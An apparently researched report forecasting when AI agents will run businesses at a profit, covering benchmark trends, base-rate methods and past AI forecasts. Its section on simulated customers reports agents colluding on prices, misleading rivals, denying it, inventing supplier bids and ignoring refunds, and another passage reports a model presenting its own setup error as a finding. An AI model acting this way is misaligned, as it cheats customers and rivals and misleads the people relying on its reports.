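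Agents also do worse on tasks from ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon at OpenAI was therefore roughly three hours when the best models had reached the 16-hour limit of METR's tests. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the METR chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He is right about the level of performance, but his case is weaker on the speed of improvement, since the success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

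Task length may also be the wrong measure of difficulty for paid work in general. On the Remote Labor Index, a model's success rate does not fall as projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety found that agents still fail at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but finish some long ones in minutes. So an agent with a one-week horizon could not necessarily do every week-long job, and it is not obvious what horizon an agent would need to run a business for six months.

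### Falling costs

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the same rate applied to running a shop, the $4,000 a month that Andon Market's agent spent on computing would fall to about $300 within a year for the same quality of management.

Owners rarely buy the same quality, though, because people give models more to do as they improve. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models also remain expensive, and that many tasks don't justify paying for Fable 5.2.

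The cost per task differs widely even among leading models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of professional assignments, at about 5% of the cost per task. OpenAI sells Astra, and Fable's score covers nine fewer tasks. In Andon Labs' real-money trial, Astra sold nothing, so its lower cost would not have made it profitable.

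### Extrapolating to a threshold

One way to estimate when agents will pass 80% on the Remote Labor Index is to extend the trend in their scores. Forecasters often do this kind of extrapolation in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction, because a straight line through the percentages eventually goes above 100%. On the log-odds scale, going from 2% to 4%, which doubles the successes, counts as much as going from 96% to 98%, which halves the failures.

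The calculation begins by converting the scores:

- 2.5% becomes ln(0.025/0.975) = −3.66
- 41.3% becomes ln(0.413/0.587) = −0.35
- 80% becomes ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39

The best score rose from −3.66 in October 2025 to −0.35 in November 2026. That is a rise of 3.31 in 13 months, so the slope is about 0.255 a month. With more than two scores, a forecaster would fit the line that passes closest to all of them. A score of 80% corresponds to 1.39 on this scale, which is 1.74 above the November score. At 0.255 a month, that rise would take 6.8 months, which gives June 2027.

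The score from mid-2026, eight months after the launch, is a check on the line. The line passes through about 16% at that date, and Fable 5 scored 15.8%. This is encouraging, but one score close to the line can't establish that the line will stay straight.

If the calculation uses Claude Opus 5.5 instead, it starts from 21.3%, or −1.31 in log-odds. The slope drops to 0.181 a month and the distance to 80% grows to 2.69, so reaching 80% takes 14.9 months, until February 2028. The table shows the dates for three thresholds.

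| Threshold | Using Fable 5.2 | Using Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | December 2026 | June 2027 |
| 80% | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 95% | December 2027 | October 2028 |

The choice between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, two models from the same company, moves the 80% date by eight months, from well before the end of 2027 to just after it. Fable 5.2 is the right model for asking about the best agent available. Opus 5.5 belongs to a line of models that has cost less per unit of text, so its date may be a better guide to what a small business could afford.

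The shape of the curve matters about as much. A straight line through the percentages, using Fable 5.2, reaches 80% in December 2027. If the score instead keeps multiplying by the same factor, it reaches 80% in February 2027 and soon afterwards passes 100%, which is impossible. Luck in the launch score matters less. Six successes out of 240 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 5%, which moves the June 2027 date by a month or two either way.

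All of these dates rest on the assumptions that whatever raised the scores last year will continue at the same pace, that the projects, evaluators and equipment will stay comparable, and that agents can in principle pass nearly every project. If a tenth of the projects depend on something agents can't do at all, such as judging music by ear, the curve will flatten before it reaches 95%. The method also gives no probability for the date it produces. A forecaster still has to decide how wide the error around June 2027 should be, and two models eight months apart suggest that it should be wide.

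### How far a score is from a profit

The 80% success threshold is a convention, and a business has a different one, the success rate at which it breaks even. In an invented example, a client pays $300 for acceptable work and nothing otherwise, and the agent's computing costs $100 per project. The agent breaks even if one third of its projects are acceptable. With a success rate of 41.3%, it earns an average of about $24 per project, and with a rate of 21.3%, it loses about $36. If computing cost $50, the weaker agent would also make a profit.

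This is optimistic because it assumes a rejected project costs only the computing. A freelancer who fails six in ten clients soon stops getting work. An agent could avoid that by taking only the jobs it can do, but it would have to know which those are, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work. The index also supplies every job with a brief, so it doesn't test whether agents can find customers, which most failed to do in the real-money trials.

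#### Professional standards

Epoch AI measured the gap between benchmark scores and usable work by testing models on its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standard Epoch expects of employees, and a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

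A task that scores 65% is still a failure, because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, which a manager skimming the report might have believed.

Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models, and none met the employee standard on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. This gap is a good reason not to infer business ability from benchmark scores.

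The test is small and covers one research group's work. It also changes over time, because Epoch drops the tasks that models master. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks will always make agents look somewhat worse than they are.

#### Errors over many steps

Running a business requires long chains of decisions, in which small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the result, its chance of completing 200 steps is 0.99^200, or about 13%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 82%.

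Most errors in a business can be repaired, so an agent can make money without a perfect record. An agent that prices soda too low can raise the price the next day. In Vending-Bench, an agent with 99% reliability on each message would have essentially no chance of an error-free year over 3,000 messages, yet the leading agents finish with thousands of dollars. If an agent catches and fixes nine in ten errors before they do damage, 99% reliability works like 99.9%.

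So the important measure is how often an agent makes a mistake that it can't undo or doesn't notice. For example, it might give away its stock or break a rule that gets its payment account closed. Unnoticed mistakes are worse in long projects because, as Ballerano points out, later decisions build on them. Errors also repeat. An agent that misjudges what customers will pay tends to do so every day, and the multiplication above doesn't account for this because it treats each step as independent.

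#### Simulated customers and dishonest profits

Simulated customers are easier to please than real ones. In Vending-Bench, their purchases depend on factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week. They are already walking past the machine, and they don't compare the shop with Amazon or talk the agent into a 99% discount for fun. Rent in the simulation is $2 a day, while Andon Market pays $7,500 a month.

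Some of the profit in these simulations also came from conduct that would get a real firm into trouble. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

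TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The article connects this behavior with the model's record balance of $11,182. But Opus 5 set that record running alone, so the broken agreements must have happened in the Arena, where it had rivals. It is unclear how much money any of this behavior brought in. In a real shop, customers who didn't get their refunds would dispute the charge with their bank, and price-fixing is illegal, so some of these gains would later turn into costs.

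#### Rivals with the same agent

Competition reduces profits even when agents collude. In an Arena round in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 finished with 37% less than it averaged when running alone. An economist would expect a drop, but the exact percentage means little because this was a single round.

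The same thing can happen in online advertising, the source of every sale in Andon Labs' latest real-money trial. Suppose a sale leaves $40 before advertising and 2% of people who click on an advertisement buy something. Each click is then worth 80 cents. If a better agent persuades 4% to buy, each click is worth $1.60, and the agent's owner earns the difference while rivals still bid 80 cents. Once rivals rent the same agent, they can all bid up to $1.60, and the auction pushes the price of a click towards that level. Most of the gain then goes to the company selling the advertisements.

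The advantage may not last long. Andon Labs estimates that Chinese models trail Western ones by about 111 days on Vending-Bench, and anyone can buy access to most leading models the day they are released. Businesses take longer than that to adopt new tools, so early users have some time, and a narrow product with few sellers may never attract a bidding war. Ten agents in a trial could avoid competing with one another by each selling something different, though copies of one model may have similar ideas.

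## How can a base rate be set for something that has not happened yet?

Forecasters can set a base rate for something that has never happened by counting the years or attempts that have passed without a success. The past frequency of zero would be a poor forecast, because every invention had a past frequency of zero until it was made. For agents that reliably make a profit, the simplest version of this method gives a probability of about 1% to 17% for the next year, depending on when the counting starts.

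### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed the standard formula while working on an odd problem: how likely is the sun to rise tomorrow, if all anyone knows is that it has risen every day so far? After s successes in n trials, his rule of succession puts the probability that the next trial succeeds at

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that before the first trial all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The formula then follows in a few steps:

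1. Draw a line from 0 to 1 and pick p as a random point on it.
2. For each trial, pick another random point. The trial succeeds if its point lands to the left of p, which happens with probability p.
3. After n trials, the line has n + 1 points on it, counting p itself. They divide it into n + 2 gaps.
4. The next trial adds one more point. Since all the points are random in the same way, the new one is equally likely to land in any of the n + 2 gaps.
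5. If s trials have succeeded, s points lie to the left of p, and so do s + 1 of the gaps. The next trial succeeds if its point lands in one of those, so its chance is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

With no successes, this becomes 1/(n + 2). Developers have been building agents from language models for about four years, and in none of those years did agents become reliably profitable, so the rule gives a chance of 1/6, or about 17%, for the next year. Counting from 1956, when AI research began as a field, gives seventy years of failure and a chance of 1/72, or about 1.4%. The chance of a success within three years is 1 − (5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8) = 37.5% after four failures and about 4% after seventy.

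The two forecasters agree on the facts but disagree about which failures count as evidence. A sensible starting date excludes the years in which failure is almost no evidence about the chance of success today. In 1990 nobody could have handed a program a bank account and told it to open a shop, so the lack of a profitable agent that year is no reason to doubt the agents of 2027. This favors a recent date, but taken too far, the argument makes failure irrelevant. Starting in 2025, when the first Project Vend trial took place, gives two failed years and an estimate of 25%, while starting again with every new model gives 50% each time, however often the previous ones failed.

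### Davidson's first-trial probability

That initial 50% is hard to defend, because people know before an ambitious project starts that it will probably take more than a year. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) shows that the rule works badly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Someone who applied the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years.

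Davidson, who wrote the report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, kept Laplace's way of counting failures but replaced the 50% with a number that the forecaster has to choose and justify. He called it the first-trial probability. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

1/(n + 1/first-trial probability)

A first-trial probability of 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. If it is 1/300 instead, then after 64 years without success up to the end of 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364. The chance of success within the sixteen years to the end of 2036 is then about 4%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule.

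A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies an even chance of success within 299 years, as judged before any work began. Davidson based it on several kinds of undertaking that resemble AGI in some way. He listed 11 successes in science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such lists leave out. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1/170 chance of being settled each year. Technologies that transform work and society are so rare that he used them to set an upper limit of 1/130. He considered all these arguments fairly weak, favored a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and thought that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

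The table applies his formula to profitable agents, with both starting dates.

| First-trial probability | After 4 failed years | After 70 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 16.7% | 1.4% |
| 1/10 | 7.1% | 1.3% |
| 1/50 | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 1/300 | 0.33% | 0.27% |

The starting date matters a great deal in the top row but hardly at all in the bottom one, because years of failure do little to change an estimate that assumed early success was unlikely. A figure of 1/300 would be far too low for agents that already sell things to strangers. A figure of 1/10 is easier to defend, since it implies an even chance of success within nine years of the first language-model agents, but the formula does not determine this value.

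How fast the estimate falls also depends on the number of "virtual successes", imaginary successes that the forecaster adds to the record before the real trials start. The formula above uses one. With v of them, n becomes n/v. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, fifty failures lower it to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/200 with half of one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson preferred values between a half and one, and found that the choice within that range mattered little when he counted trials in years.

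#### Researchers and computing power

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and machines than a year in 1960, so Davidson also counted trials in other units. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI. In another, it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing anyone has used to develop an AI system. These were his estimates for AGI by the end of 2036:

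| Unit of a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The estimates go up because research and computing were growing unusually fast, so each future year contains more trials. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, while the total number of US researchers had historically grown by 4.3% a year. Davidson combined the three versions, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a low estimate of 1% and a high estimate of 18%.

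#### Objections

Davidson estimated how likely success in developing AGI would be within the first 50 or 100 years, then worked backwards to the chance in the first year. Cutting those years into months changes almost nothing, since there are more trials but each has a smaller chance. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method "useless" because a "first trial" of AGI is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. That complaint is fair if a forecaster guesses the first-year chance directly, which Davidson did not do.

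Giving every year the same underlying chance is also unrealistic. If AGI needs ten breakthroughs in sequence, it can't arrive in the first year, and the yearly chance should rise before it falls. Davidson simulated such sequences, keeping the chance of success within the first century the same, and after about fifty years they agreed with his simple formula to within a factor of two. This supports using the formula for a field that began in 1956, but much less so for a count that starts in 2023, because the formula gives higher probabilities than the sequences do in the early years. If profitable agents still need several separate advances, such as better memory and better judgment of what customers want, the 7% in the table is too high for that reason alone.

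Another worry is that the method would give alchemy a fairly high chance of success. Davidson replied that a forecaster would choose different inputs for turning lead into gold, with a much earlier start, a lower first-trial probability and a large initial chance that it is impossible. He was less confident that the method could handle small changes in a definition. He chose his inputs using broad comparisons, so a slightly easier version of AGI might get the same probability. This is a serious weakness for the 2027 question, because the answer depends heavily on the exact wording and no first-trial probability is precise enough to reflect that.

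The most important omission is what AI systems have learned to do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the day were far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before 2026 cut his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Five years later, the same omission makes the figures too low. Counting 2021 to 2026 as six more failures lowers the calendar-year estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, even though AI improved greatly over that period.

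### Counting attempts instead of years

Laplace's rule also works for attempts. All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' MMM-Bench lost money, so the rule gives a sixteenth business of the same kind a 1/17 (about 6%) chance of making a profit.

Statisticians often also report an upper limit, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with the losses. If each business makes a profit with probability p, the chance of 15 losses in a row is (1 − p)^15. This equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. At any higher success rate, 15 losses in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this limit, giving 20% here.

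The calculation requires the attempts to be independent and alike, but they were neither. Each model ran five businesses, so those five shared the model's weaknesses. In the extreme case, where a model's five businesses always succeed or fail together, the trial has only three independent results, and the upper limit rises from 18% to 63%.

The businesses also differed in which model ran them. Pooling them gives an average success rate across three models, but anyone hiring an agent would choose a single model. Using only Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses avoids this problem, but the upper limit on the success rate is then 45%. Either limit applies only to these models making a profit within 77 hours, and can't be applied to a six-month period or to the models of mid-2027.

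When most businesses fail, dependence between them makes the trial in the 2027 question easier to pass, because copies of one model with one good idea might all succeed together. If each of ten businesses has an 18% chance of making a profit, the chance that six or more succeed is about 0.4% when they are independent and 18% when they all succeed or fail together.

### From yearly to cumulative probability

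Forecasts come in different time spans, so comparing them takes some conversion. A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance that the event has not happened after three years is (1 − h)^3. A forecast of 35% within three years leaves 65% for "not yet", so

h = 1 − 0.65^(1/3) ≈ 13.4% a year

Dividing a three-year probability of 35% by three gives 11.7% a year, which is too low. An annual hazard of 11.7% gives only a 31% chance over three years, because each year's hazard applies only if the event has not already happened.

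Assuming a constant hazard is convenient but has little justification here. The hazard should rise if agents keep improving, whereas under the rule of succession it falls, because each year without success lowers the estimated chance of success in the next. The table compares three sets of yearly hazards that give nearly the same total probability.

| | Constant | Doubling every year | Rule of succession after four failures |
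|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 13.4% | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| Second year | 13.4% | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| Third year | 13.4% | 22.4% | 12.5% |
| Within three years | 35% | 35% | 37.5% |

Three people could therefore agree on a probability of roughly 35% by the end of 2029 and still differ by a factor of three in their probabilities for 2027. It also follows that someone who expects rapid progress should put most of the probability late in the period. If nothing has happened after the first year, someone who assumes a doubling hazard lowers their estimate only slightly, from roughly 35% to 31% for the remaining two years.

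The hazard also varies within a year. A six-month trial that starts in January 2027 can't produce a result before July, so nearly all the probability for the 2027 question falls in the second half of the year, unless a suitable trial is already under way.

### Human businesses, old inventions and AI benchmarks

Counting failures uses only the record of the event itself. A forecaster can instead look at similar events that happened, or could have, and see how often or how quickly they occurred.

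A natural starting point is the survival rate of new businesses run by people, which is stable in official figures. Of the private-sector establishments that opened in March 2013, 79.6% were still open after one year and 34.7% after ten, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau's *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) gives the same 79.6% after one year for 569,419 establishments that opened about two decades earlier. In the 2013 group, 20.4% closed in the first year, and an average of about 9% of those remaining closed in each of the next nine years. Survival varies more between industries. Only 29.1% of the 2013 group's information businesses, and 24.5% of those in mining, oil and gas, lasted ten years.

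A business can stay open without making a profit, since its owners can cover losses from savings for years, and owners can close a profitable business because they have found a better job. The establishments that opened in 1994 also started with about seven jobs each, so they have little in common with a website that has $1,000 in the bank.

Each year the Federal Reserve Banks survey firms with fewer than 500 employees and ask whether they ended the previous year at a profit, at break-even or at a loss, according to FRED's *Small Business Credit Survey*. The Cleveland Fed's *Fed survey* (2026) describes profitability as fairly steady in the latest round. But the sample is not random, and it includes long-established firms while missing businesses that failed in their first months. The share of profitable firms in the survey therefore probably overstates how likely a six-month-old business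 is to be profitable.

Figures like these can show how demanding the 2027 question's standard is, but not when agents will meet it. If three in ten comparable human businesses made a profit in six months, agents as good as human founders would usually fail a test that requires more than half of their businesses to do so.

For the timing, a better comparison might be the delay between a technology's first demonstration and its profitable use. Thomas Edison showed his electric lamp to the public at the end of 1879, and his first New York power station was making a profit by 1884. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but the DC-3, often called the first airliner to make money from passengers alone, did not enter service until 1936. If half of all technologies become profitable within five years of their demonstration, and the yearly chance is constant, a technology that is not yet profitable has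 about a 13% chance of becoming so each year. If it takes 33 years for half to become profitable, the chance is about 2%. Some technologies never become profitable, and a list of delays between invention and profit leaves them out. Concorde, for example, first flew in 1969 and never earned back its development cost. It is also unclear when to start counting for agents, because the vending machines in Project Vend already seem to have made a steady profit with human help.

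AI benchmarks suggest much shorter delays. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, while scores on Vending-Bench 2 only tripled in about a year, so progress varies even among benchmarks related to business. Researchers also tend to build benchmarks that are just out of reach, since a test that every model will fail for twenty years can't be used to compare them. Benchmarks as a group are therefore problems that somebody expected AI to solve fairly soon. The goal of running ten profitable businesses wasn't chosen for that reason, and a successful business has rivals who can respond by cutting their prices, which doesn't happen with a good benchmark score.

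### Choosing between reference classes

Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, each with its own base rate. Rescheck Desk, the MMM-Bench business that sold energy reports to builders, belongs with new American businesses, online businesses, businesses with $1,000 of capital and businesses run by Claude Fable 5.2. The wide classes contain hundreds of thousands of cases that barely resemble it, while the narrowest contains five, all of which lasted 77 hours.

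The argument for using base rates anyway comes from research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They found that people underestimate how long their projects will take because they focus on the details of the case and neglect how similar projects turned out. Critics reply that forecasters can get the answer they want by choosing which past technologies to use for comparison. For example, comparing agents with electric light instead of aviation leads to the forecast that agents will be profitable soon.

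Davidson recommended using several reference classes and weighting each by its relevance. The weights are still a matter of judgment, but they are explicit, so others can change them. They should also be updated as failures accumulate. Suppose a forecaster in early 2023 gave equal weight to two views of profitable agents, one with a hazard of 50% a year and one with 2%, for an average of 26%. Four years of failure had a 6% chance under the optimistic view and a 92% chance under the pessimistic one, so the optimistic view's weight drops from 50% to about 6%, and the average hazard drops to 5%.

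This correction works well against forecasts that agents would have succeeded long ago. It can't separate a forecast of success in 2027 from one of success in 2040, because both implied the failures so far. To choose between them, a forecaster needs evidence about how close agents are to being reliably profitable.

### When a trend should override the base rate

Davidson thought his method was a poor choice wherever people can measure progress towards a goal. It would be pointless to use it to predict how many transistors will fit on a chip, because that number rose at a fairly steady rate for decades and a forecaster could extend the trend. The same is true for the release date of a phone that the maker has already announced.

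Epoch AI reviewed models of AI timelines and found that those based on reference classes gave later dates than those based on how AI systems develop. It rated Davidson's the best of the reference-class models. This doesn't show which approach is right, but anyone who uses only base rates should expect to get a relatively late date.

A trend deserves more weight than a base rate if it has been steady, if it measures the thing in question, and if we know what level counts as success. The log-odds trend in Remote Labor Index scores is arguably steady, but it measures freelance work, and no one knows which score corresponds to a profitable business. Revenue per dollar spent would be a much better measure, because the break-even point is one dollar. Fable 5.2's businesses took in 41 cents for each dollar they spent, not counting computing costs. That is only one result, but if Andon Labs repeats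 the trial with new models every few months, there will soon be a trend to extrapolate.

For now, the trends are a good guide to whether agents will get better at the work, and the base rates are a useful check on how often new things pay off when real customers first use them. But whether anyone runs the required trial doesn't depend on either. If nobody has started one by July 2027, the probability of a "yes" falls to almost zero, whatever the base rate was.

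## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Early forecasts of AI were mostly too optimistic. Forecasts since about 2021 have mostly been too cautious, though how cautious depends on who made them. Around the start of 2025, a group of enthusiasts predicted that year's scores on two difficult benchmarks almost exactly. At about the same time, the median AI researcher in a large survey expected AI to reach a mathematical milestone in 2054, but AI reached it in 2026.

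### The early record

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That deadline passed more than forty years ago.

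Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined how AI predictions in general had turned out, using a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of them to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year given a 50% chance. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. About a third of the 95 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

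Armstrong and Sotala attribute the poor results largely to a lack of feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years has nothing to learn from in the meantime.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet column used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 27% of AI researchers' predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% for people working specifically on AGI and 47% for futurists. The groups were small, but the clustering in that range seems real and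 seems weaker among ordinary AI researchers.

A forecast that AI was twenty years away was wrong in 1970, though the same forecast made in 2012 may turn out to be right. If someone would have made it in both years, it provides no information about when AI will arrive.

### The 2016 survey and its wording

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues tried to get better answers by asking many researchers the same questions. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The invitation did not mention the topic, so people with strong views about AI's future had no special reason to respond.

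Some respondents named the years by which an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. On average, the researchers gave a 50% chance that within 45 years unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

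A smaller group of researchers estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so this date should be no later than the date for every task. The researchers put it 122 years away, which was 77 years later. They had probably never thought about either question in detail, and seeing a list of actual jobs may have made full automation seem harder.

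Forecasts also changed depending on whether researchers were asked for a year or a probability. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Alexander gives the example of an image-classification milestone. Researchers asked for the year by which it had a 50% chance of being reached said 2020, while those asked for the probability of reaching it by 2026 said 50%. The 2027 question asks for a probability by a fixed date, so it may draw more cautious answers than "when will agents become reliably profitable?"

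The answers also varied with where people had studied. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people at everything in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citations made no clear difference. If the forecasts drew on technical knowledge, the researchers who knew most should have given different forecasts from the rest.

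*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 296 researchers surveyed in 2019 gave about the same date for human-level machines as the 2016 survey, although they expected many smaller milestones sooner. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median date then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. Headline dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that using the median respondent instead of the average changes the result a lot, and that there is little reason to think this is an improvement.

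### Two verdicts on the 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey also covered 32 smaller milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school history essay. By mid-2023, enough of the predicted dates had passed for Alexander to grade the forecasts. He found that the researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and he called the overall result "just right". They had predicted that AI would manage the history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did. Their only large error was being 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

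The Brier score of the same survey's forecasts is less flattering, at 0.21. Anyone could have scored 0.25 by giving every milestone 50%.

Alexander's count can detect a bias towards early or late dates, but unlike the Brier score, it doesn't measure how well the researchers distinguished the milestones that would come soon from those that wouldn't. Someone who gives every event 50% may be right on average without knowing which ones to expect, and would get a Brier score of 0.25. A calibrated forecaster who can sort events into a 30% group and a 70% group scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the same as the researchers. So they knew something about which milestones would come first, though not much.

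The researchers' errors also offset one another. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, they expected progress in games and robotics too soon, and progress in language and programming too late. An agent running an online shop works mostly with language and code, so the forecasts that were too late are more relevant to it.

When Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, the forecasts were much less accurate. By Alexander's count in June 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the researchers expected. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had happened before the survey. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median answer for that milestone was 2027.

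The count of nine early milestones and none late exaggerates the problem, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, about three of the 32 milestones would arrive before their 10% dates. Eight did, which is well above three, but ChatGPT alone reached five of the milestones a few months after the survey, so the early arrivals were closer to one big surprise than to eight separate ones.

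Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current year. The typical milestone date moved three years later in the six years between the two surveys, half as far as it would have moved if researchers had always given the same number of years.

### A Millennium problem in 2026

The largest forecasting error so far is in mathematics. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, on 8 September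 2026. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of copying an approach that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent months developing. OpenAI denies having had access to their work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea, so the result is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. It still came decades before most researchers expected, and Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

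Other forecasters expected such a result sooner, but not by 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert on a panel of 339 gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Help is easier to achieve than a solution, which may explain part of the gap between this panel and the survey. It can't explain all of it, because forecasters on Metaculus also expected an earlier date under stricter conditions. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, and the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

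Todd himself had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected that producing a new insight would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers.

One event of this kind can't discredit a 10% forecast. Judging forecasters requires many questions, chosen before anyone knows the answers.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate and disease. They worked in teams from June to October, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for persuading others as well as for accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

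The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group of forecasters assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. The MATH benchmark contains problems from school competitions, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
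| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts gave these outcomes more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did, but still put all four below 50%. The four outcomes are not independent, because better language models raised all the scores at once. The expert figures also come from very few people. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) counts nine AI specialists on a related question about the arrival of advanced AI.

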